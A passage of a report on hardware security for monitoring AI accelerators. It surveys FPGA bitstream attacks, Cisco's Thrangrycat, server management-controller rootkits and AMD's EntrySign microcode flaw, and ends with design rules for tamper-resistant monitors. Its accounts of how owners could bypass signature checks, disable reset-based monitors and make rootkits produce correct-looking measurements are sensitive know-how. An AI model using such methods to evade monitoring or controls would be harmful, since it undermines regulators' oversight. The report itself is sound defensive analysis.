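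Ender and colleagues suggested some partial measures to make the attack harder on existing chips. A manufacturer can make its design harder to understand, or add wiring to the circuit board that cuts the power and erases the battery-backed key when it detects the attack. An owner with a soldering iron could soon defeat the extra wiring.

Xilinx played the problem down. A spokesperson told All About Circuits that the only proven way to carry out the attack required close physical access, and advised customers to build tamper protection into their products. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, the company described the attack as being as complex as known power-analysis attacks on the same chips. But Starbleed can be carried out in an afternoon with a cable, whereas power analysis, which already gave capable attackers a way in, requires measuring equipment and considerable skill.

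*Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren't as Bad as You Think* (2020), William Wong's article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, made a fuller case against alarm. Wong accepted that the attacks were valid but pointed out that many products don't depend on encrypted bitstreams, and that a remote attacker may have trouble reaching the configuration port. Each FPGA design is also specific to one product, so an attacker has to work out what the circuit does before making a useful change. Wong acknowledged that this last protection is weaker for the standard FPGA boards in data centres, but said that those boards used newer Xilinx chips that were immune.

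These are good arguments when the attacker is remote, but the owner of an accelerator has close physical access to it. An accelerator is also a standard product, so what an attacker learns from one unit applies to thousands of others. The claim that the newer chips were immune also turned out to be too strong.

### Attacks that need a laboratory

Before Starbleed, the published attacks on Xilinx's bitstream encryption needed physical measurements. Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues (2011), in *On the Vulnerability of FPGA Bitstream Encryption against Power Analysis Attacks*, extracted keys from the Virtex-II, an older chip, by power analysis, which often requires modifying the circuit board to measure the chip's power use. A later version of the attack measured electromagnetic radiation instead, which avoided the modification but needed an oscilloscope taking five billion samples a second. In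 2014, similar methods worked on FPGAs from Altera, Xilinx's main competitor. Chips already sold could not be repaired, but manufacturers added countermeasures to later generations.

Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, got around the encryption of a Kintex-7 without its key. They shone near-infrared light through the back of the silicon, which is transparent to it. Transistors reflect the light differently when they are on than when they are off, so the researchers could find the wires carrying the decrypted file and read the bits as they passed. The attack requires expensive optical equipment and access to the back of the chip. Better protection of the cipher circuit against power analysis would not have stopped it, because the researchers read the data after decryption.

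A year later, *Key Extraction using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2018) described an attack on the key itself in UltraScale, the generation after the 7-series. The researchers heated spots of the battery-backed memory with a laser and measured changes in the current the chip drew, which depend on the bits stored there. They warned Xilinx in December 2017. Any chip that keeps secrets in the same kind of memory (SRAM) is in principle vulnerable, and a software update can't change how the memory reacts to heat.

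The microscopes for this work usually cost between $500,000 and $1 million. Krachenfels, Lohrke and colleagues (2020) managed the same kind of attack for about $100,000 by adapting a cheaper commercial laser station. That is a lot for one hobbyist, but not for a company that smuggles accelerators. Estimates of how long a physical protection will last should allow for such price drops.

How much an attacker gains from such a laboratory attack depends on what the chip was protecting. If thousands of chips load the same secret design, one successful attack reveals it, even when each chip has its own key. To forge files for chips with individual keys, however, the attacker has to repeat the laboratory work on each chip. If the chips check a public-key signature instead, they hold nothing that would help an attacker forge one, because the manufacturer keeps the private signing key.

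### The signature check that chips could skip

Xilinx had added such signatures, using RSA, to UltraScale and its successor UltraScale+. It had also replaced CBC with a mode that both encrypts and authenticates, and added a checksum that the chip verifies every 256 bits during decryption. In 2020 Ender, Moradi and Paar reported that they could not mount Starbleed on these chips.

*A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022) corrected that two years later. It describes four attacks, including one on the new checksum that makes Starbleed possible again. All four work only on chips set up outside Xilinx's recommendations, but there were many options, and the same researchers thought it likely that some customers had chosen insecure settings.

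*JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) showed a way to bypass the signature check too and load an unsigned design onto UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, even when the fuse meant to allow only signed designs is set.

The cause was again the order of events. The chip has to hold the complete file before it can check the signature, and a separate buffer for the whole design would take up too much space. Xilinx therefore had the chip store the unchecked design in the fabric, where it would later run, and wait for a command to begin the check. That command came at the end of the file, in a part that the signature did not cover, so an attacker could replace it with the usual commands for starting the chip and run the design unchecked. The check therefore failed one of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, that it must always be invoked.

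The researchers had no inside information. They used fuzzing, in which a program feeds a device huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and looks for odd behaviour. One test found the flaw on a development board after 32,768 attempts, in 17 hours. The whole project ran about 83 million tests in roughly two weeks and also rediscovered the basic Starbleed flaw on a single UltraScale+ board in about eight days. Xilinx had never published the details of its configuration engine, but this did little to protect it.

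To use the flaw, an attacker has to change the file in the memory chip or load one through a configuration port. MITRE's *CVE-2023-20570* (2024), the official record of the vulnerability, lists all versions of AMD's Alveo data-centre accelerator cards built on these chips as affected.

Unlike Starbleed, this flaw has a workaround. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), customers can program another fuse that makes the chip accept only encrypted files. The chip decrypts a signed file only after it checks the signature, so an attacker who skips the check gets a scrambled design that doesn't work. AMD adds that customers who don't need secrecy can handle the encryption key however they like. The researchers tried and failed to extend their attack to break the encryption.

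But someone has to set the fuse on each chip, and before this flaw was known there were good reasons not to. Ender and colleagues mention that some designs are already public, and that US government guidance from 2022 recommended only authentication to protect against swapped files. A scanner manufacturer who reads the advisory will probably set the fuse on new units, but the owner of an exported accelerator who wants to run unapproved firmware will leave it unset.

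Researchers have also found ways around authentication on Xilinx's Zynq chips, which combine an FPGA with ordinary processors. In 2019 the security company F-Secure showed that one mode of the Zynq UltraScale+ failed to authenticate the part of the file that tells the processor where to begin. Xilinx recommended switching to the mode that uses RSA signatures. *Achilles Heel in Secure Boot* (Ravi, Jati and Bhasin, 2024) describes a flaw in the older Zynq-7000's first-stage boot loader that let an attacker bypass the RSA check completely. Xilinx had earlier cited authentication as the reason the Zynq-7000 could resist Starbleed. The boot loader is software, so the flaw can be fixed, but the fix protects only devices that refuse to run the old version.

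### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved towards FPGAs that are already running. *FLARE* (2025) targets FPGAs shared by several customers, as in a cloud data centre. A customer can replace one part of such a chip's fabric while the rest keeps working. The attack causes a fault during this replacement that changes the address where the new circuit goes, so the adversary could be another customer of the shared chip rather than someone with a laboratory.

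An AMD bulletin from July 2025, relayed on server manufacturer MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* page, describes a flaw in the Zynq UltraScale+. After start-up, the chip's management firmware handles encryption and fuse-writing for other processors, and a flaw in how it handles their requests could let them overwrite protected memory. Unlike Starbleed, this flaw can in principle be fixed by a firmware update.

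*SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, concludes that attackers can often break or bypass bitstream protection. The newest break it cites is from 2024. The absence of later breaks in the survey is weak evidence that current chips are secure, since JustSTART appeared several years after the chips it affects.

Microchip says in its documentation on *Bitstream Encryption and Authentication* that its devices always encrypt and authenticate the bitstream, using a factory key if the customer doesn't supply one, and that the encryption key changes after every block to resist power analysis. Customers therefore can't choose the unencrypted configuration that JustSTART exploited. These are the vendor's own claims, though. In 2012, researchers reported finding a hidden way into an older chip from Microsemi, which is now part of Microchip, but that finding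 remains disputed.

### Rules for accelerator firmware

The Xilinx cases suggest rules for designing an accelerator that has to resist tampering by its owner. Most importantly, the chip should authenticate a complete firmware image or licence before it obeys any part of it, including fields that look harmless, such as a length or an address. It should start this check itself rather than wait for a command in the file. It also has to keep the copy it checks in memory that the owner's programs cannot change before the chip uses it. Xilinx saved space by using the fabric as a buffer, and accelerator designers will be tempted to do something similar. Cisco made a more basic mistake when it built a root of trust on an FPGA whose bitstream had no authentication.

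Designers should keep keys separate so that an attacker who gets one doesn't get the others. In the 7-series, an attacker who got past the encryption also got the authentication key. On an accelerator, a whole generation of chips might reasonably share a firmware decryption key, if leaking it only lets people read the code. The key that signs attestations should be separate and unique to each chip, and the key that signs firmware should never be stored on a chip.

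Finally, designers have to plan for mistakes in the parts that nobody can change. They can search harder for these mistakes before manufacture. Ender and colleagues point out that the Starbleed flaw was visible in Xilinx's documentation. Testing whether the chip matched its specification would not have caught the flaw, because the specification was wrong. They suggest using software to check a model of the design against a stated rule, such as that decrypted data must never reach a register that outsiders can read. An accelerator maker could run this check itself or let an independent reviewer run it, but a reviewer would need much more documentation than Nvidia publishes.

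Designers can also make the fixed part smaller, which leaves fewer places for a permanent mistake. Ender and colleagues describe a scheme in which the chip's fixed circuits only check the signature on a small first bitstream. That bitstream then does the decrypting, and the manufacturer can replace it if someone finds a flaw. They noted that UltraScale chips had the signature scheme this requires. But the first bitstream is signed and not encrypted, and JustSTART defeated that arrangement four years later, so the remaining fixed circuits still have to be correct.

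Any protection that depends on a fuse should be switched on at the factory, because the owner has no reason to switch it on later. An export rule or treaty that relies on a type of chip should specify in advance what happens if that type's security fails. The regulator might start inspecting the sites where the chips are, stop counting them as monitored, or require the owner to replace them. Replacing them would be very expensive, and agreeing on who pays would be easier before anyone has found a flaw.

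## Cisco: a root of trust built on a programmable chip

Cisco, which makes network equipment, gave its routers a root of trust without changing their main processors. It put the checking logic in an FPGA, a programmable chip elsewhere on the circuit board, which was supposed to stop the router if anyone had altered its start-up code. In May 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw it named Thrangrycat (CVE-2019-1649), which let an attacker alter the FPGA instead.

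The Cisco case is relevant to AI chips because nobody can add circuits to an accelerator after it is made. Any new monitor for accelerators already in use would have to sit outside the chip, as Cisco's did, and some proposals would retrofit an external processor for this purpose.

### Why Cisco put the checker outside the processor

Cisco's white paper *Secure Boot* (2015) explains the choice with the example of the 1240 Connected Grid Router, which works outdoors in harsh conditions. Few processors could survive those conditions, and the one that suited the router had no secure boot. Cisco's engineers added the checking logic to a programmable chip already on the board, at little cost. Cisco had begun using secure boot on its smart-grid routers in 2009 and later extended it to switches and other products.

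Cisco also argued that its approach was safer than secure boot inside a processor. Processors usually relied on one or two public keys, and Cisco knew of no commercial product that could revoke a key once the matching private key had leaked. Chip makers sold the same processor models with and without secure boot, so someone in a warehouse could swap one for the other. An attacker would find it harder to replace a component that the router needed for other purposes.

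These are reasonable arguments about the processor. Cisco wrote that the anchor of trust had to be "rigorously controlled", but it didn't explain how it protected the FPGA's own configuration. The 1240 later appeared on the list of affected products.

### How the module could stop a router

*Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019), by the Red Balloon team, examines one router model, the ASR 1001-X. Cisco calls the checking component in such products the Trust Anchor module. In this router, the module is a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA, and the main processor is an Intel Xeon.

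When the power comes on, the FPGA loads its bitstream from a small memory chip beside it. The bitstream sets up the checking circuit and contains the microloader, the first code the main processor will run. The FPGA checks the microloader and passes it to the processor by behaving like an ordinary memory chip. The processor then fetches the next program, the bootloader, from separate memory chips, and the FPGA checks that too. A sound bootloader then verifies the operating system's signature.

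If the bootloader fails the check, the FPGA resets the processor through one of its output pins, but only after about 100 seconds. The altered code runs in the meantime. Kataria and colleagues call this delay a design flaw, and it gave them time to study both the bootloader and the microloader on a running machine.

### Nothing checked the checker

The FPGA could not authenticate its own bitstream and loaded whatever the memory chip contained. The router's operating system included a tool for updating that memory, and the tool accepted any file without verifying who had made it. Anyone with root access, meaning full control of the operating system, could therefore rewrite the root of trust that was supposed to catch tampering with the router's software.

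The bitstream contained a checksum meant to catch accidental errors. It used no secret key, so an attacker could change the file and calculate a new checksum to match.

Cisco's remaining protection was that Xilinx's bitstream format is hard to interpret. Kataria and colleagues considered it infeasible to reconstruct the whole circuit from the bitstream, since a Spartan-6 has tens of thousands of logic cells. But the chip has only 150 to 550 pins, and it can affect the rest of the router only through them. The team worked out how the bitstream controls the pins and disabled the one that resets the processor. This changed 15 bytes of the bitstream, not counting the checksums.

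The checking circuit was intact and could still detect an altered bootloader, but it could no longer stop the processor. The router might still print error messages, but an attacker could suppress them by also changing the bootloader. Red Balloon told FierceTelecom, a trade publication, that the Trust Anchor on its test routers kept reporting that the device was trustworthy.

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamperproof and always invoked. Cisco's module ran at every start, but it was no harder to tamper with than the operating system it protected.

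### From administrator to remote attacker

According to Cisco's (2019) advisory on the flaw, an attacker would need administrator rights on the router, access to the underlying operating system, and an exploit written for that hardware model. The attacker could gain that access through another vulnerability or, on some products, through a method that Cisco documents and supports.

Red Balloon had found a vulnerability in the web interface of IOS XE, the operating system on the ASR 1001-X. The interface failed to filter what users typed into a form, so an administrator could use the form to run commands with root access. Combining the two flaws let an attacker rewrite the FPGA over a network. Cisco (2019) released a patch for the web flaw, CVE-2019-1862, on the day of disclosure.

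Both attacks seemed to require an administrator's password, which made them look less serious. James Chambers, who found the web flaw at Red Balloon, later wrote on his site, jamchamb, that he had found a companion flaw at the same time, but it was disclosed later. The companion flaw allowed cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in administrator's browser send commands without the administrator's knowledge. With all three flaws, the team needed no password to attack a router that cost about $10,000.

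For an AI chip control, the web flaws matter much less than the unprotected bitstream, because a data centre's owner already has administrator rights and can open the case.

### How far the flaw reached

Cisco's list of affected products has about 150 entries, including routers, switches, firewalls and modules for telephone lines. Ang Cui, Red Balloon's founder, gave FierceTelecom his company's estimate that tens of millions of devices might be vulnerable, but the team demonstrated the attack only on the ASR 1001-X.

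Kataria and colleagues argue that their methods could work on every Trust Anchor built with a Spartan-6. Cisco's view was that an exploit for one hardware model was unlikely to work on another, although an attacker could reuse the research process. These views are compatible, because one exploit worked on every unit of a model, but an attacker had to repeat some of the development work for the next model. Having to repeat that work would protect AI accelerators less than it protected Cisco's products, because a large data centre may contain thousands of identical boards.

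Cisco said it knew of no malicious use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total" in an assessment that the vulnerability database GCVE dates to November 2024. The lack of reported attacks is somewhat reassuring, but Kataria and colleagues warn that an attacker could alter the FPGA without being detected, because nothing verified its configuration while the router was in service.

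### The repair, and two accounts of the fault

Cisco had no workaround. It issued fixes model by model, with release dates that ran into January 2020. In most cases, customers had to reprogram a low-level hardware component on site, and if this failed, the device could become unusable and need replacing.

The fix would protect a clean router against the known attack, but an already compromised router might not accept it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) warns that an attacker could prevent later updates to the module, and Kataria and colleagues' modification did this on the ASR 1001-X.

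Cisco and Red Balloon disagreed about what had gone wrong. Cisco described an improper check in the code that manages FPGA updates, a flaw that new software could correct. Kataria and colleagues blamed the choice of a reprogrammable chip for a job that required a fixed one, and concluded that a proper fix needed new hardware. Cui said owners would have to replace the chip. Few were likely to do so soon, since such equipment can stay in service for one to two decades.

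Which account is right depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can reach the router only through its software has to use the update path, so a better check there may be enough. But with physical access, an attacker can write to the memory chip directly, and an FPGA that can't authenticate its bitstream will presumably load the altered one.

According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, an analysis by another security company, Cisco also publicly disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor at all. Cisco's own documents are inconsistent about whether that name covers secure boot. In a security overview, Cisco lists the Trust Anchor module and Secure Boot as separate features and says the module provides an "immutable device identity". In a 2015 data sheet, it puts both under the heading of Trust Anchor Technologies, and in a blog post it describes the module as protecting the entire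 secure boot process.

The distinction would matter to a regulator. If Cisco was right that the component holding the identity keys was unaffected, a compromised router could still have signed a truthful statement of its identity while running altered code. The regulator could have trusted that statement, but not one saying that the router was running approved software.

Cisco has since had to correct mistakes in later stages of start-up. In 2020 it disclosed that faulty boot scripts could let an attacker break the chain of trust, and in 2021 it disclosed a faulty signature check that let someone with physical access run unsigned code on Catalyst 9000 switches. Its own staff found both flaws. Cisco (2025) reported in September that IOS XE did not properly validate software packages, so a highly privileged user, or anyone with physical access, could install code that ran at every start. Protecting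 the FPGA's bitstream would not have prevented any of these flaws.

### Adding a monitor to an accelerator board

Suppose a government requires the owners of existing accelerators to fit a small monitoring device to each board. The device is meant to report to a regulator and halt the accelerator if the owner breaks a condition, such as a limit on where the accelerator can operate.

Something the owner cannot rewrite has to authenticate the monitor's configuration. The obvious candidate is a boot ROM inside the monitor, with the regulator's or manufacturer's public key in fuses. The ROM should check the complete configuration at every start and reject old versions with known flaws. Checking only when an update arrives would repeat Cisco's problem, because the owner can take the memory chip off the board and rewrite it. The host server can't do the checking because the owner controls it.

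A newer FPGA with a built-in signature check would improve on the Spartan-6, but JustSTART bypassed such a check on Xilinx's UltraScale chips. An ordinary microcontroller with a small, well-reviewed boot ROM would probably be better. Kataria and colleagues also recommend checking every part of the chain of trust continuously while the device runs. That helps only if the monitor is separate from whatever an attacker can change, because an altered monitor could report the expected values.

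Even a perfectly authenticated monitor fails if it can't stop the accelerator. Cisco's FPGA stopped the processor by sending a reset signal, so the processor kept running if no signal arrived. An owner could defeat a similar monitor by cutting one wire or holding it at a fixed voltage, without changing the monitor's software. Kataria and colleagues advise designers not to rely on an FPGA pin to control a processor's reset, and to encrypt communication between components where possible.

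A safer design would stop the accelerator unless it receives a permission signal from the monitor. A steady voltage can't serve as that signal, because the owner can supply one from another source. Instead, the accelerator must challenge the monitor, as a regulator challenges a chip in attestation, and continue only if it receives a valid signature. Removing the monitor then halts the accelerator, but so does a fault in the monitor.

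Cisco's design had some dependence of this kind, because the main processor got its first code from the FPGA and would not have started without it. But that code was not secret, so an owner could presumably have put a copy in an ordinary memory chip. A monitor is hard to remove only if it supplies something that a substitute can't, such as a signature made with a key that never leaves the monitor.

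However, the accelerator now has to enforce the rule. Its firmware must require the signature, and its root of trust must prevent the owner from replacing that firmware. Existing accelerators would need a firmware update from the manufacturer, which the owner has a strong incentive to decline. An external monitor can therefore halt an accelerator reliably only if the accelerator's own root of trust is uncompromised.

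Without the accelerator's cooperation, most of what the monitor can report is about itself. It can sign its location, for example, but the owner can detach it, leave it running in the declared building and ship the accelerators elsewhere. A casing that detects when it is opened would make this harder.

### Building the monitor into the chip

A monitor in the accelerator's silicon avoids several of these problems. The owner can't unplug it, and the connections it uses to stop the computing circuits are inside the chip's package, where overriding them would take fault injection or invasive probing. Cisco's concern about swapped processors also matters less here than in a router, where the processor is a replaceable part. The accelerator is the scarce item that the rule is meant to control, so an owner who wanted to swap it for an unmonitored one would have to obtain another accelerator.

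But only the chip's designer can build in such a monitor, and only in new chips. A mistake in its fixed circuits would be permanent, as Xilinx found with Starbleed. A foreign government would also find a built-in monitor hard to inspect. A separate monitor could come from a manufacturer that both sides accept, and inspectors could take samples apart without destroying an accelerator each time. And if the built-in monitor ran rewritable firmware that nothing authenticated, it would have the same flaw as Cisco's module.

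The two can also work together. On the H100 boards that have a separate Microchip controller, an owner who overrides it still has to get past the GPU's own firmware check. For a new accelerator, the best arrangement is probably to build in a small circuit that stops the chip from running without a valid signature, and to leave measuring and reporting to an external device that the owner can be made to replace when someone finds a flaw.

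## Rootkits in server management controllers and processor microcode

The server around an accelerator contains several other small processors, and whoever alters their code can change what the rest of the machine does and reports. A hardware-level rootkit is hidden malicious code or logic that sits below the operating system and can survive its reinstallation. The term excludes malware that disappears when an administrator wipes the disk, and it excludes a manufacturer's own management firmware, which runs below the operating system but isn't hidden or malicious.

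An attacker can put such a rootkit in the firmware of a separate controller on the circuit board, in a processor's microcode, or in the circuits of a chip. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out ordinary programs. Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues explain in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* that microcode updates let manufacturers correct processors already in use. An attacker has to alter a circuit during the chip's design or manufacture, because software cannot change circuits after delivery, but firmware and microcode can be changed for as long as the server is in service.

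### The computer that manages the server

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators remotely switch the server on and off, see its screen, install an operating system and update firmware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) calls its version iLO. iLO has its own processor, memory, network port and operating system, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off.

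Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018), in *Subverting your server through its BMC*, studied iLO 4, the management controller in two generations of HPE servers. They found that the controller can read and write on the server's PCI Express bus, the type of connection that links many accelerators to the host processor. They used this access to take full control of the server's operating system from the controller.

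In February 2017 the team found a flaw in iLO 4's web server that let anyone who could reach it skip the login and run their own code. HPE released a fix that May. When the team scanned the public internet in January 2018, they found about 3,800 iLO 4 controllers. Judging by their version numbers, about two thirds still lacked the fix.

Périgaud and colleagues then examined whether an attacker could stay in the controller permanently. At start-up, iLO 4's bootloader checked the signature on the kernel, the core of its operating system, and the kernel checked the rest. Nothing checked the bootloader, so an attacker could replace it with one that accepted an altered kernel. The controller also accepted old firmware with known flaws. The researchers warned that few tools existed to find a rootkit there, and that people cleaning up after a break-in usually change the hard drives without checking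 the hardware.

### iLOBleed

In December 2021 a Tehran security company, Amnpardaz, reported that attackers were using a rootkit of this kind, which it named iLOBleed. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020. Amnpardaz did not identify the attackers, and nobody established how they first got in. They could have installed the rootkit through the controller's network port or from the server's operating system with administrator rights, so unplugging the controller's network cable would not have kept it out.

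The attackers disguised iLOBleed as a module of the iLO firmware. It gave them full control of the server, but Amnpardaz saw them use it only to wipe the disks repeatedly. If an administrator reinstalled the operating system, the next wipe would erase everything again. Amnpardaz thought the wiping was a blunder, because such an expensive tool could have stayed hidden much longer if its users had not drawn attention to it.

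The rootkit survived firmware updates that would otherwise have removed it, because the infected controller handled its own updates. The controller blocked the new firmware but displayed the messages and log entries of a successful update. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that it also took the new version number from the update and showed it in the web console.

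The attackers had overlooked the appearance of the login page, which HPE had redesigned in newer firmware versions. An infected controller might therefore claim to run version 2.55 while showing the login page from version 2.30. This mismatch was the best sign of infection Amnpardaz could offer at first, and the company acknowledged that the attackers could easily fix it.

HPE responded that the vulnerability was old, that the rootkit affected only iLO 4, and that HPE had provided the fix in 2017 (notice reproduced in BugZero, 2022). In the HPE Community forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), someone from Amnpardaz replied that a fully updated server could still be at risk. An update would fail on a controller that was already infected, and an attacker could downgrade a clean one, infect it, and then make it appear up to date again. The newer iLO 5 had a setting to prevent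 such downgrades, but HPE had left it off by default.

HPE was right about the flaw, but its fix only helped controllers that had installed it and could not be downgraded to earlier firmware. Many had not installed it. *The iLOBleed Implant*, a report by the firmware security vendor Eclypsium, counted 7,799 iLO controllers reachable from the internet, including 5,126 iLO 4 controllers and 2,322 older iLO 3 controllers. iLO 5 added a hardware root of trust, but Eclypsium warned that allowing downgrades could undermine it.

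### Flaws in newer controllers

Several manufacturers buy their controller firmware from the same supplier, so a single flaw can affect many server brands. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware made by AMI. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login remotely, and AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium lists AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use MegaRAC.

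CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. The flaw broke the assumption that only an authorised administrator could give the controller orders. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* points out that the controller is outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources, so conventional network defences are of little use once an attacker has taken it over.

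The flaws in Supermicro's controllers have more to do with roots of trust. Nvidia's security researchers found the first one, which let an attacker with administrator access to the controller install malicious firmware. Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the firmware security company Binarly bypassed that fix and found a similar flaw on another board, the X13SEM-F, which Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust for its controller.

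To check new firmware, the controller computed a hash over the parts that a table listed as signed, but it took that table from the file it was checking. An attacker could rearrange the file so that the hash still covered all the genuine code, while different code occupied the place from which the controller would run. The signature would still be valid, so the controller would accept the file. Xilinx's chips had a similar fault because they acted on instructions in a file before verifying that the file was genuine.

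The root of trust on the X13SEM-F should have caught the altered firmware at the next start, but the board checked only the bootloader and not the kernel that loaded after it, so Binarly's test kernel ran. The board also let Ivanov's team install older firmware. A buyer who read "root of trust" in the documentation would probably have expected stronger protection.

Supermicro confirmed both flaws and issued new fixes in September 2025. GCVE (2025) records no known exploitation of the bypassed fix, and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) likewise records none for the flaw that defeated the root of trust. But GCVE's assessment is dated four days after publication, which left little time to detect an attack designed to stay hidden.

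### EntrySign and AMD's microcode

An attacker who controls the microcode can change what a processor does when it executes an instruction, such as adding two numbers or reading from memory. Koppe and colleagues demonstrated Trojans of this kind in 2017 on AMD's old K8 processors, including some that a web page could trigger. Newer AMD processors accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. In February 2025 Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in that signature check.

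AMD signs a hash of each update, which is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. Otherwise AMD's signature on the first file would also fit the second. For the hash, AMD used a function called AES-CMAC, which does a different job. Two parties who share a secret key use CMAC to detect changes made by outsiders, and it offers no protection against someone who knows the key. In simplified form, it works through a file one block at a time:

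X_i = E_K(X_(i-1) XOR M_i)

Here M_i is the i-th block of the file, X_i is the running result, and E_K is encryption with the key K. Anyone who has K can reverse the encryption and work out a filler block that gives an altered file the same final result as an official one. A proper hash function has no key that makes this possible.

Every affected processor had to contain the key K to check updates, and AMD had used the same K since the first generation of its Zen processors. According to TechSpot, K was also an example key printed in documents from NIST, the US standards institute. Using a secret key instead would only have delayed the problem, because every processor would still have shared it. EntrySign was therefore a class break, meaning that one attack worked on all the affected processors, and carrying it out did not require a laboratory.

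An attacker needed administrator's rights on the machine itself, which the operator of the data centre has but a customer renting a virtual machine doesn't. The Google team demonstrated the attack by altering the instruction that programs use to get a random number. Heise's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* reports that the altered instruction returned 4 every time.

Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD had a fix in December. The two companies planned to disclose it on 3 February 2025 to give customers time to install the update, but Asus accidentally mentioned it in release notes about a week early. AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected, then added Zen 5 in April. The flaw therefore affected every generation of its EPYC server processors from the 7001 series to the 9005 series.

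The faulty check was in the processor's read-only memory, which AMD could not rewrite. Xilinx had faced a similar problem with Starbleed and could not fix chips already sold, but AMD closed the gap with a microcode update, because such updates can change how a processor handles later ones. A microcode update lasts only until the processor resets, however, so the server has to load the fix at each start before anyone can load other microcode. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) therefore advises that an operating-system update is not enough and that owners need a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, from the server's manufacturer.

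For the same reason, malicious microcode doesn't survive a restart by itself. It qualifies as a hardware-level rootkit only if something below the operating system reinstalls it, which an altered BIOS could do. Eclypsium notes that iLO can update the BIOS, so an attacker who controlled the management controller might also be able to keep malicious microcode in place.

### What EntrySign meant for attestation

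The EntrySign flaw let a server's operator change the microcode of a processor running a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD acknowledged that malicious microcode could expose or alter the virtual machine's data. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google said the flaw could also compromise dynamic root-of-trust measurement, a method of starting a measured program on a computer that is already running.

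For processors that support SEV-SNP attestation, AMD added evidence of the fix to the attestation report, though some of them first needed another firmware update. A customer can now refuse to send data to a machine whose report lacks that evidence, and a regulator could reject the machine's reports. The regulator could not make the owner install the fix, but would know that it was missing.

This works only while the attestation report is reliable. A separate security processor signs the report, which helps because EntrySign affects the microcode of the main processor cores. On EPYC Milan processors, however, an owner who has extracted the attestation seed could presumably forge the evidence of the fix.

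### How altered code can produce a correct measurement

Suppose a measuring program has to check a server's firmware. It reads the firmware from memory and computes a hash:

m = H(read(a))

A program measures firmware by reading it from its address and hashing the contents. The measurement will be wrong if something beneath the program controls the read, even if the program is genuine and the hash function is sound. A rootkit in the controller that holds the firmware can supply a clean copy whenever a program reads it and run the altered copy the rest of the time. The protected register then stores the expected value, and the root of trust signs it.

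Altered microcode could interfere at an even lower level by changing the instructions that carry out the read or the hash. The demonstration with random numbers suggests that it could also let an attacker replay an old report. If a verifier runs on the compromised server and gets its random numbers only from the processor's instruction, the numbers may repeat, and the old report could pass. A regulator avoids that problem by choosing the number on her own computer.

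Hiding everything is difficult, though, because a rootkit's developer has to anticipate every way someone might check. iLOBleed's developers slipped up on something as simple as the design of a web page. Timing can also reveal a rootkit if false answers take longer to produce than true ones. But a defender can't count on such mistakes, particularly against an owner who can rehearse on spare machines with the same software the regulator uses.

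### Defences that still work

The more reliable defences read or replace the firmware by a route that the suspect code does not control. For example, an independent chip can measure the firmware by reading the controller's memory directly before the controller is allowed to start. This chip must itself be hard to rewrite, unlike the FPGA in Cisco's routers. An owner may still be able to defeat the check by soldering in a device between the memory and both chips that sends clean firmware to the measuring chip and different firmware to the controller. An intruder on the network could not do this.

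An unchangeable first stage of code, such as a boot ROM, would have stopped an attacker from replacing iLO 4's bootloader. But each stage must also verify the next. Supermicro's board verified the first stage but then ran an unverified kernel, which was little better than not checking.

Recovery images help after an infection. A recovery image is a clean copy of the firmware, kept in memory that the running firmware can't overwrite, which the server restores when a check fails or an administrator asks. iLO 4 had a recovery kernel, but it was in the same update file as the main kernel, so it offered little protection against someone who could rewrite both. The decision to recover also has to come from outside the suspect firmware, because otherwise the controller can falsely report a successful recovery, as infected iLO controllers did with updates.

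In January 2022, Amnpardaz published a free scanner that copies the firmware from an iLO controller and, according to Padvish's *What is iLO?*, compares it with a list of known good versions. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* explains that owners previously had no practical way to do this. Such a tool could still miss a better rootkit if the infected controller handles the request for a copy, because the rootkit could return a clean one.

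Comparing firmware across many servers can reveal a previously unknown rootkit. Servers of the same model with the same settings should hold the same firmware, apart from details such as serial numbers, so an unexplained difference deserves attention. This works well for a company looking for an intruder who has infected a few servers, but an owner who is the attacker can put the same altered firmware on every machine. To detect that, a regulator needs a reference copy from the manufacturer.

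She could also take boards at random and have a laboratory read their memory chips. If a share p of the boards carries altered firmware, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 per cent of the boards have been altered, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This assumes the owner can't predict the sample or restore clean firmware before handing the boards over, so inspectors would have to choose and collect the boards themselves. They would also have to examine the memory that holds the BIOS, because any malicious microcode in the processor is lost when they unplug the server.

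### Which claims about an accelerator are at risk

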